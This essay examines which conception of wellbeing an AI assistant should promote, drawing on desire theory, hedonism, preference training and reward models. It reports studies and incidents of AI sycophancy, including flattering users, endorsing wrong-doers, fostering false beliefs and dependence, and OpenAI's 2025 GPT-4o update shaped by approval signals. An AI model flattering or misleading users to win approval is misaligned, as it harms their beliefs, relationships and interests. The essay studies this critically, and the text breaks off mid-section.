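# Which Conception of Wellbeing Should an AI Assistant Try to Promote?

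## Why an assistant needs an idea of what is good for its user

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its developers shape its behaviour largely by finding out which replies people prefer. Wellbeing is what is good for a person, and a reply that someone likes may not add to it. This hardly matters when the request is for a spreadsheet formula, but it matters a good deal when a woman asks whether to leave her job. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what would make one answer better for her than another.

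The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. This is broader than the word's meaning in a health clinic, since health is plausibly only a part of it. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the donor. Similarly, an assistant's reply can be honest, lawful and harmless to everyone else and still leave the user no better off.

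### What people bring to assistants

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, and most of their requests are unrelated to work. The share of such requests rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Over the same period, writing fell from 34.1% of requests to 21.4%, and practical guidance replaced it as the most common purpose, at 28.1%, according to OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness.

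The trend is weaker than it looks. Practical guidance gained only two percentage points, and it leads because writing's share shrank. These shares come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers only personal accounts. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests, but some of that fall may be due to people moving their coding to Codex.

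The share of AI conversations that involve advice about the user's own life depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations and counted only those in which people asked what they themselves should do, with questions of the form "Should I...?" About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans agreed to share. Health was the largest of its 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations, but the figure rises to 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for any health content and emotional support counts as health. Even on the strictest definition, about 6% of conversations are requests for help with a decision in the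 user's own life.

People use assistants at least as much for learning. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which draws on earlier data, reports that tutoring alone accounts for roughly 10% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that prompts about classwork and homework in the United States peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and rise on Sunday evenings.

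### How preference training works

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. If someone types a question into a model trained only this way, it may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Preference training, one of the main remedies, adjusts the model to produce the kinds of reply that people, or models imitating them, prefer in comparisons.

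In the classic version, the model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a rater picks the best one. Developers ask for comparisons because people make them fairly consistently. Scores out of ten are less consistent because one rater may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same rater may be harsher on some days than others.

The developers then use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model. Its input is a request and a reply, and its output is a single number, the reward *r*. A standard formula links the numbers to the choices. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

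1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater picks A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. A high reward therefore means only that raters would probably pick the reply, and the calculation doesn't include what happened to anyone who followed it.

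After that, training can continue without the raters. The assistant writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the comparisons, but the signal still comes from the raters.

Developers can also replace the rater. To improve Claude's advice about relationships, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios. A second copy of Claude then graded the replies against the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude ought to behave. The signal then depends on what the constitution's writers put in it rather than on what somebody happened to like, so the writers need some view of what good advice is. Anthropic concedes that how to define and measure good guidance from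 an AI is still an open question.

For many tasks, an assistant can be trained on raters' choices alone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that preference training works well where people can judge success at once, for example whether an answer followed the instructions, explained something clearly or produced working code. A rater can check a summary against the original document, but has nothing similar to check advice about a marriage against. It may take six months to learn whether the advice was good, and the rater has to judge it long before then.

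### Approval as a proxy

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what one cares about. Momentary approval is a user's favourable reaction to a reply when it arrives, such as a thumbs-up or a choice of that reply over another. It is a proxy for whether the reply did the user some good, and a reasonable one, since people tend to dislike useless answers.

When a proxy becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Suppose a call centre finds that its best staff finish their calls quickly because they know the answers, so the manager starts to pay by the number of calls per hour. Staff learn to hang up on difficult customers, and soon a short call is no longer evidence of competence.

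The same thing can happen to approval. Suppose a rater's choice reflects both how much a reply helps and how agreeable it is to read. Among ordinary replies, the two may go together. But an algorithm that pushes approval upward will increase whichever is easier to increase, and it is much easier to make a reply about a failing business warmer than to make it wiser. The best-known result is sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that pleases the user but is not warranted by the facts. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the model they began with, because a reward model's scores become unreliable for replies unlike any that raters compared. The penalty limits the damage, but the score still does not measure how the user's life goes later.

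Anderson and colleagues give the practical reason why companies don't train assistants directly on how users' lives go later. Outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal take time to appear, and a company has to follow up with users to learn about them. Ratings are immediate and plentiful, so companies train on those instead. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that providers would train and test for long-term wellbeing. They also observe that the current approach is hardly neutral, since it counts a reply as successful if the user endorses it at the end of the exchange. Developers who would rather take no view about what is good for users therefore adopt this one by default.

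### A student and her exercises

In an invented case, a first-year programming student asks an assistant every evening to finish her exercises, and it does. She rates every reply highly, feels relieved, and says that her life is going well. But she cannot write a loop on her own, meaning the few lines of code that make a computer repeat a step.

By the standards of preference training, this reply is a success, because the code runs and the user is pleased. Anderson and colleagues list coding among the tasks for which immediate preference remains a reasonable objective, and they are surely right about a working programmer in a hurry, who might receive exactly the same reply. But nobody needs the program the student hands in. Her teacher set the exercise so that she would be able to write the next one. Whether approval is a safe guide to a reply's success therefore depends on what the person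 needs the answer for, not on the subject of the request.

It is hard to say how many real students resemble her. In *College student AI (mis)use by major/field*, Reid (2026) discusses a survey of 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities and another by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, and finds computer science students among the heaviest users of AI. Heavy use doesn't prove that they share her habit, since the field has many accepted uses for the tools. OpenAI found as many as 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested themselves, and 58% of those included the learner's own attempt. That is encouraging, but it covers only people who set out to test themselves. For homework in general, the company says it cannot yet establish from its analysis how much is productive practice and how much is a search for quick answers.

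### What wellbeing is, what causes it and how to measure it

Five conceptions of wellbeing bear on whether the arrangement is good for the student. On a desire view, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Hedonists say that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. If wellbeing is life satisfaction, it depends on her own overall judgement of how well her life is going. On eudaimonic accounts, which go back to Aristotle, wellbeing is functioning well as a person, for example through growth, purpose, good relationships and the use of one's abilities. According to self-determination theory, from psychology, people thrive when they satisfy their needs for autonomy (acting willingly and by one's own values), competence and relatedness (connection with other people).

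Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonist theories, desire theories and "objective list" theories, which say that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places eudaimonic accounts in the last group. It treats psychologists' interest in contentment and life satisfaction as broadly hedonist, but how a person feels can easily differ from how she judges her life. A woman may be miserable for a month and still sincerely think that her life is going well.

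People who argue about these conceptions often confuse three questions: what wellbeing is, what causes it, and how to measure it. For example, one person may believe that having friends is itself part of a good life, while another believes that only pleasant feeling is good for us and that friends are a dependable source of it. Both will advise a lonely man to see more of his friends, and both may use a questionnaire to ask him whether he has anyone to rely on, so their disagreement can stay hidden for a long time. The disagreement becomes visible in a case like the student's. If the ability to program is part of her wellbeing, she is worse off tonight, whatever she feels. If it is only a cause of good feeling later, she has lost something only if lacking it later makes her feel worse, which may never happen.

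Researchers' definitions of wellbeing do not always distinguish what is good in itself from what is good only for what it brings. Anderson and colleagues, for example, use "well-being" for the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, and they decline to commit to any one philosophical doctrine. That is a sensible way to start a project, but it leaves open which of those outcomes are good in themselves.

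An assistant seems to need a general idea of wellbeing to help users choose between different goods. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that we seldom appeal to wellbeing when we explain our choices. I listen to this music because I enjoy it, for example, and need not add that enjoyment is good for me. On this view, an assistant could consider enjoyment, health, friendship and skill one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we do weigh such goods against one another, as when someone is offered a highly paid job far from friends and family. This seems right, and it matters more for assistants than for most of us, because about a quarter of the personal guidance people seek from Claude is about careers. Someone who asks whether to take such a job already knows that money is useful and friends are good to have, and wants help deciding between them.

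Psychologists distinguish between a construct, which is the thing they want to know about, and a measure, which is the question or test they use to find out about it. Suppose a tired man wants to know how well he sleeps, so he buys a wristband that counts the hours he lies still at night. The construct is how well he sleeps, and the measure is the wristband's count. The wristband has high reliability if it gives nearly the same count for nights that were nearly the same. Its validity is the degree to which the count captures how well he sleeps. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If he lies awake without moving until four every morning, the wristband will consistently show eight hours and be wrong. Reliability still matters, because a count that varied at random could not track his sleep at all.

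A measure is valid only for a particular construct. A thumbs-up is a fairly valid measure of whether a user liked a reply, but someone would need further evidence to show that it also measures her wellbeing, and the evidence required depends on the conception of wellbeing. The same holds for the established questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues suggest developers could use. They name the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which measures people's overall verdict on their lives, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Our student might well score high on the first and lower on the accomplishment questions of the second, and a developer could not decide which result to act on by making either questionnaire more reliable.

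## What users approve of and what they want

Suppose a man falls out with his brother over the sale of their late mother's house and asks an assistant to write an angry email. He gives the draft a thumbs-up and comes back for six more over the next month. When he is calm, though, he would say he wants to be friends with his brother again. He also doesn't know that his brother held up the sale because of an illness. If he knew, he would want to visit his brother and wouldn't send any email.

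The man approves of the drafts and repeatedly chooses them. On reflection, after weighing this wish against his others, he wants something that the emails make less likely. If he were fully informed, he would want something else again. Developers can easily record approval and repeated choice from ratings and usage figures. To learn what he wants on reflection, they would have to ask him at a good moment. Nobody can observe what he would want if he were fully informed.

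### Getting what one wants

Philosophers also call the desire view of wellbeing the desire-satisfaction theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its present popularity to economics. Pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare from one person to another, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. If a woman pays £12 for a cinema ticket, an economist infers that the film is worth at least £12 to her. From enough choices like this, the economist can rank her preferences and put a price on many of them.

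A developer who counts thumbs-ups reasons much like a desire theorist, but the desire theory is about getting what one wants, which is different from believing that one has it. If a woman wants her son to arrive home safely, she gets what she wants only if he does. An assistant that assures her he is fine may earn her approval without making him any safer. Her approval depends on what she believes when the reply appears, often long before it is settled whether he got home.

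So even if the desire theory is true, a user's approval is at best weak evidence that a reply was good for them. It is still some evidence, because someone who wanted a recipe and got a poem will rightly disapprove.

### Whether people know their own good best

One can set out the case for approval as a short argument:

1. People know best what is good for them.
2. Their approval of a reply reveals what they want.
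3. So developers who want to do users good should train assistants to win approval.

Desire theorists have a special reason to accept the first premise. On their view, a person's wants determine what is good for her, so an expert has no further fact to discover. But they have to say which wants count, and the simplest answer, that her present ones do, is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a boy who is so angry at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself to punish her. He would plainly be better off if he put the gun down. An assistant that aims at momentary approval relies on something close to this present-desire version of the theory.

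A natural repair is to add up the satisfied desires over a whole life. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected by imagining a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure. Anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a very strong desire for more and suffers badly without it. An addict would satisfy that desire every day for the rest of his life, so the sum would be high, even though nobody has a good reason to start taking the drug.

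An assistant could work like Parfit's drug if it made people uneasy about deciding things alone and then relieved the unease. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes a small group of users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and grew distressed when they neared their message limits. The study does not show that Claude created the need. In about a quarter of the conversations with marked dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. But a measure based on satisfied requests would rank these users among the best served.

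Desire theorists can answer Parfit by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Most of us would prefer not to be addicts, and that preference outranks the morning craving. This priority also helps when one person's desires conflict. The man with the angry emails wants to hurt his brother and also wants him back, and the second desire is the one about his life as a whole. However, this doesn't settle every conflict. A woman may want, for her life as a whole, both to be a surgeon and to be at home while her children are small, and there may be no fact about which she wants more. The reply she approves of may then depend on how she happened to phrase the question.

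People's desires about their lives as a whole can also be poor guides to their wellbeing, because they may know too little about the alternatives. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan who began training as a monk when he was very young. He can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either job, so he chooses to stay. He might well have a better life outside.

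Adaptive preferences, which are desires that have shrunk to fit what a person can get, raise a related difficulty. The social theorist Jon Elster compared them to those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman whose firm has turned her down for promotion five times might sincerely say that she never cared about management. If wellbeing is getting what she wants, the firm has improved her wellbeing by lowering her ambitions. An assistant that takes her word will help her be content in her current job.

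The usual reply is to count only informed desires, so that the best life for someone is the one she would want if she knew all the facts. This resolves the monk's case but is less help with the case of the woman at the firm, who may know all about management and have stopped wanting it anyway. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The informed-desire theory implies that this is the best life for her, which some philosophers accept and others take as proof that the theory is false.

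Desires that a person would have but doesn't raise a more technical problem. Suppose the monk would want to garden if he knew what it was like. If someone moves him to the garden today, he gets nothing that he actually wants. A theorist who says the move is still good for him is no longer explaining his good by his desires. According to the encyclopedia, she now holds that gardening is good for him whether or not he wants it, and uses the imagined desire only to find this out.

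Aristotle thought that we desire things because we believe they are good. The same view appears in the encyclopedia, with the example of writing a great novel. People want to do this because they think it is worth doing, and they don't think its worth comes from satisfying a desire. This seems right about novels, but less so about a preference for strawberry jam. Where Aristotle is right, a user's approval is only evidence of a desire, which is itself only evidence of what is good for the user.

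The first premise therefore holds in part. People usually know more than any assistant about their own tastes, history and priorities, and less about the facts and the likely consequences. An assistant can also talk to the monk, an option the philosophers' examples leave out. It can describe a gardener's day, suggest that he try the work for a week, and then ask what he wants. This brings him closer to an informed desire without anyone guessing what that desire would be. If the assistant instead acts on a guess, it may override him in the name of his own wishes, which is a form of paternalism.

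### Whether approval reveals what people want

The second premise is easier to test, and the best experiment concerns quarrels much like the one between the brothers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to the study's 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

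People who had talked to the agreeable assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They rated the quality of the assistant's replies about 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Random assignment had spread the good and bad cases across both groups, so the agreement must have caused the higher ratings.

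In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the wrongdoer in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. Half of those who read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who read a critical one. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no difference to these judgements, and neither did whether participants believed a human had written it.

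These results are strong evidence against the second premise, but weaker evidence that agreeable replies are bad for the people who get them. The researchers compared praise with criticism and did not include a neutral assistant, so some of the difference may be due to criticism making people more contrite. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants were presumably in the right. Willingness to apologise is mainly good for the other person, and on a desire view a participant's stubbornness is bad for her only if she wants to mend the relationship, which the researchers did not ask about. The "dependence" in the title refers to participants saying, after one conversation, that they intended to come back.

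Assistants with no special instructions show the same tendency. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Across a wider set of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure covers only replies that took a clear side. On general advice questions, the typical model took a clear side in 885 of 3,027 replies, so the comparison leaves out most of its advice.

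Sharma and colleagues looked for the same gap between approval and benefit among real users. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really her own, or acting against her values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, which is close to what a person wants on reflection. A summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, gives the example of someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative. The assistant might confirm her suspicion without question, tell her to put self-protection before communication, or draft a confrontational message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

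The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They could seldom see what happened to users afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's in a check. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and severe cases are so rare that a few misreadings could make up a good share of them.

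To measure users' approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the risk involved false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or delegated actions. When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it drafted, gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average, and many expressed regret. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave more than average.

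I find this last contrast the most useful result in the study. Users who approved of a response can come to regret it when they find out what went wrong. A man will probably notice if his brother stops speaking to him. But if he has come to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and an assistant encouraged that belief, he has no reason to withdraw his thumbs-up, because as far as he knows the assistant told him the truth. If he wanted the truth, he didn't get what he wanted, and his later ratings won't show that unless something else changes his mind.

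The ratings have limits as evidence. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each rating applies to a whole conversation, so we can't tell how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiment makes that comparison by randomly assigning participants to an assistant, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

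### From approval to training

Even if approval were a fair guide to what people want, it might not remain one after developers trained on it. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

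The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update did well on the company's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update. It began the release on a Thursday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and started to withdraw the update on Monday.

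This account does not prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The A/B test is more informative, because users favoured a model that OpenAI judged unfit within days, while a few people who felt vaguely uneasy about it were right. But OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback that weekend, so users helped to expose the fault that their approval had helped to hide.

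OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let such problems block a launch. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch sycophancy a user comes to regret, such as approval of his angry emails, but it won't catch sycophancy he never regrets, such as support for his belief in imaginary spies.

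A carefully built preference model may do less harm than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the number of replies to choose from grew, so the preference model had apparently learned neither to favour such replies, as users do, nor to avoid them.

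Developers can also produce sycophancy while aiming at something else. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after they were trained to be warmer. The researchers asked each model every question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a belief in a wrong answer, and counted how often the stated belief turned a right answer into a wrong one. This separates sycophancy from ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer will fail both times. Training for warmth can make these reversals more common, so a company that only wants its assistant to sound kinder may also make it less likely to correct people.

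Most evidence on how common sycophancy is comes from older models. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and the leading developers have replaced their models several times since, so the 49% figure does not measure the assistants people use at the end of 2026. But the problem has not necessarily faded. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, those with potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025, rising sharply around June. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from new models, from a change in the people giving ratings, or from users confiding more.

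### What approval does well

For most requests, the difference between what users approve of and what they want matters little. A spreadsheet formula that works is what the user approves of, would choose again, wants on reflection and would want if fully informed. Software made up about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled and had one of the lowest rates of potential disempowerment. A thumbs-down is informative in almost all conversations. OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong, and the company had reason to want more of that information.

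Approval is cheap and quick to collect, and it leaves the judgement with the person whose life it is. If developers ignore what users approve of, they have to rely on the opinion of someone who has never met those users about what they want. The man with the brother may have good reasons for his anger that he hasn't typed in. A critical reply is not more likely to be right just because it is less welcome.

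A desire theorist should therefore keep treating approval as evidence, but look for better evidence where the stakes are high and the results come late. An assistant can ask the man what he hopes will happen after he sends the email, and researchers can ask him a month later whether it did. His answers may be mistaken, or reflect hopes he has lowered to fit his circumstances, but they are at least about what he wants and whether he got it.

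### What the student wants

The programming student approves of her finished exercises and chooses them every night. On a desire view, whether the arrangement is good for her also depends on what else she wants. If she enrolled because she wants to be able to program, each evening she satisfies a small desire and frustrates a much larger one. Her ratings don't measure this, because she is rating the exercise.

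Sycophancy is not the cause of our student's problem. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that learners who found their AI tutor more sycophantic also tended to depend on it more, although this association doesn't establish that the sycophancy caused the dependence. Our student's assistant gives her correct code and may never have flattered her, so removing all sycophancy from it would not change her evenings.

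She may also not want to program. Perhaps the course is compulsory, and she wants a degree in biology and her evenings free. If she would feel the same after learning what programming could do for a biologist, then under the desire theory she is no worse off for not learning it, provided that she can still pass. Sharma and colleagues treat some lost skills similarly: someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has not been disempowered. A harder case for the theory is a student who arrived wanting to program, found after months of finished exercises that she couldn't, and decided that she had never really wanted to. A theory that counts only her present desires would imply that she is doing well.

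On the most defensible version of the desire theory, then, the arrangement is bad for her if she wants to learn to program, which she presumably does, since she chose the subject. If she doesn't, it may be perfectly good for her. The assistant should ask her whether she wants to learn, and tell her plainly that she cannot yet write a loop.

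## Feeling good

To judge whether the student's arrangement is good for her, a hedonist has to find out how she feels, whereas a desire theorist has to find out what she wants. Hedonists hold that her wellbeing consists only of the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. "Pleasure" covers every pleasant feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts contentment, relief and tranquillity as pleasures, and boredom, shame and dread as pains along with toothache.

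Hedonists claim that wellbeing consists of feeling good and nothing else. Hardly anyone rejects the much weaker claim that feeling good is one part of wellbeing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* remarks that hedonistic theories would be far less unpopular if they went no further. Hedonists value friends only for the pleasure they bring, and they can likewise welcome a pain for its results. A dog bite hurts, but it may teach a child to leave strange dogs alone.

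Jeremy Bentham, who gave hedonism its simplest form, thought that the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an odd consequence of this view with a choice between eighty years of rich human life and the faint pleasure of an oyster for as long as you like. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be better. By the same measure, an assistant would do well by keeping someone mildly amused for six hours a day. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of higher quality than others. But if two pleasures are equally pleasant and last equally long, whatever makes one better seems to be something other than pleasure.

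### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They would not know that they were in the tank. Would you plug in for life? The argument against hedonism runs as follows:

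1. If hedonism is true, life on the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides pleasure, such as contact with reality, is good for people in itself.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

Nozick thought we want to do things rather than merely seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to live in a world that other people did not make up. In a later version, from 1989, he described someone whose happiness depends on deceptions he never discovers. His friends pretend to admire his art and laugh at it behind his back, and his wife has secret affairs. Few of us would want such a life for our children. A man whose assistant praises his bad poems every night lives a mild version of it. If he never finds out and never suffers for it, hedonism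 implies that the flattery was good for him.

Nozick did not object to using the experience machine occasionally, so his argument is no reason to avoid an evening of word games with a chatbot.

Hedonists mostly attack the third premise. One rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. To test it, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already on a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% when told they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. If reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, we would expect more of the millionaires to leave. But only 24 people answered the prison version, and any status quo bias would have favoured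 staying on the machine.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias altogether. He first gave Nozick's original case to 79 students, and about 84% chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the story, such as that the machine might fail. Weijers then asked other students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life on a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. About 55% recommended the machine.

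This result is weaker support for hedonism than it appears, because Boris had much more fun on the machine. Someone could think that reality is good for him but that so much pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people which was better for Boris himself. Seventy-three chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that the survey did not offer "equally good" as an answer, which is the one a hedonist would give. Rowland answers that people who saw no difference would have split roughly evenly between the two lives, and that only one of the 73 said they saw no difference when asked to explain the choice. That seems a good reply, but some people may have chosen reality because that life does more for others, even though Rowland told them to ignore this.

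Hedonists can also accept that people have the intuition but deny that it is reliable. People who aim directly at their own pleasure often get less of it, because they cannot become absorbed in a book or a game. Those who believe that reading and friendship are good in themselves will probably enjoy them more, so we might well have this belief even if hedonism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the hedonist's best line of defence and warns against dismissing the theory after only briefly considering the machine. But explaining away an objection gives no reason to believe the theory. Rowland's result fits most naturally with the weaker claim that pleasure is a large part of wellbeing but not the whole, though on either view it is worth knowing how people feel.

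### Measuring a day

The simplest method is a mood scale. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, lists ten words for positive states, such as "enthusiastic" and "proud", and ten for negative ones, such as "upset" and "nervous". People rate from one to five how strongly they feel each, either now or over a longer period such as the past week, and researchers add up the two lists separately. Most of the positive words describe energetic states, and the list leaves out "calm" and "contented". A man dozing happily in a deckchair would get a low positive score, which makes the scale less valid if it is meant to measure pleasure.

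With experience sampling, a phone prompts people at unpredictable moments to rate how they feel right then. Researchers have typically asked for four to nine ratings a day over several days, according to *The Role of Affect Spin*. If the moments are random, more prompts come during long activities than short ones, so a plain average of people's ratings approximates their average feeling over the whole day.

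The day reconstruction method is less of a nuisance because it takes a single session. *As cold as a fish?* describes how people first divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and write a private diary of what they did. They then note when each episode began and ended, and rate how they felt during it. The diary is meant to stop them from concentrating on whatever was most memorable.

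Suppose that a woman reconstructs a sixteen-hour day in this way and rates each episode from −5 (very unpleasant) to +5 (very pleasant).

| Episode | Hours | Feeling | Hours × feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast and journey to work | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 8 | +1 | +8 |
| Quarrel with her manager | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| Supper with friends | 3.5 | +3 | +10.5 |
| Bills and washing-up | 2 | −1 | −2 |
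| Whole day | 16 | | +14.5 |

Her time-weighted average is 14.5 divided by 16, or about +0.9, so her day was mildly pleasant. A plain average of the five ratings would be −0.2, because it would count the half-hour quarrel as much as eight hours of work.

At bedtime she may still call it a horrible day. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. In the simplest version of the rule, her remembered score is the average of the peak (−4) and the end (−1), or −2.5. If the quarrel had taken another half-hour out of her work, her time-weighted average would have fallen to +0.75, but her remembered score would have stayed the same.

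*How was your day?* (Neubauer, Scott and colleagues, 2020) compared people's ratings of their feelings during the day with their reports that evening, in two studies of 242 and 175 adults. The evening reports agreed fairly well with the day's average, and either measure could distinguish a person's good days from their bad ones. People remembered unpleasant feelings as more intense than their average rating, but the worst and latest moments had only a small influence beyond that of the average. *Experience Sampling and Day Evaluations* (Miller, 2020) followed 384 undergraduates for a day and found that their average, strongest and final feelings predicted their evening evaluations about equally well, which favours neither the peak-end rule nor the average.

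When people decide whether to repeat an experience, their memory of it may matter more than how they felt during it. Neubauer and colleagues describe research on colonoscopies in which the pain patients remembered, but not the pain they reported during the procedure, predicted whether they returned for another. In a study of holidays, people's memories predicted their wish to repeat the trip better than their feelings at the time did. If conversations with an assistant work the same way, a warm goodbye could bring people back after a dull hour, but a hedonist would want the assistant to make the hour itself more pleasant.

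### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers can't easily check the reliability of a momentary rating by asking again, because the feeling may have changed, but they can compare one method with another. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* reports a comparison by Dockray and colleagues, in which 94 working women rated their feelings at the time and also reconstructed their days later. After a correction for random error, the correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The methods clearly measure much of the same thing, but they are not interchangeable.

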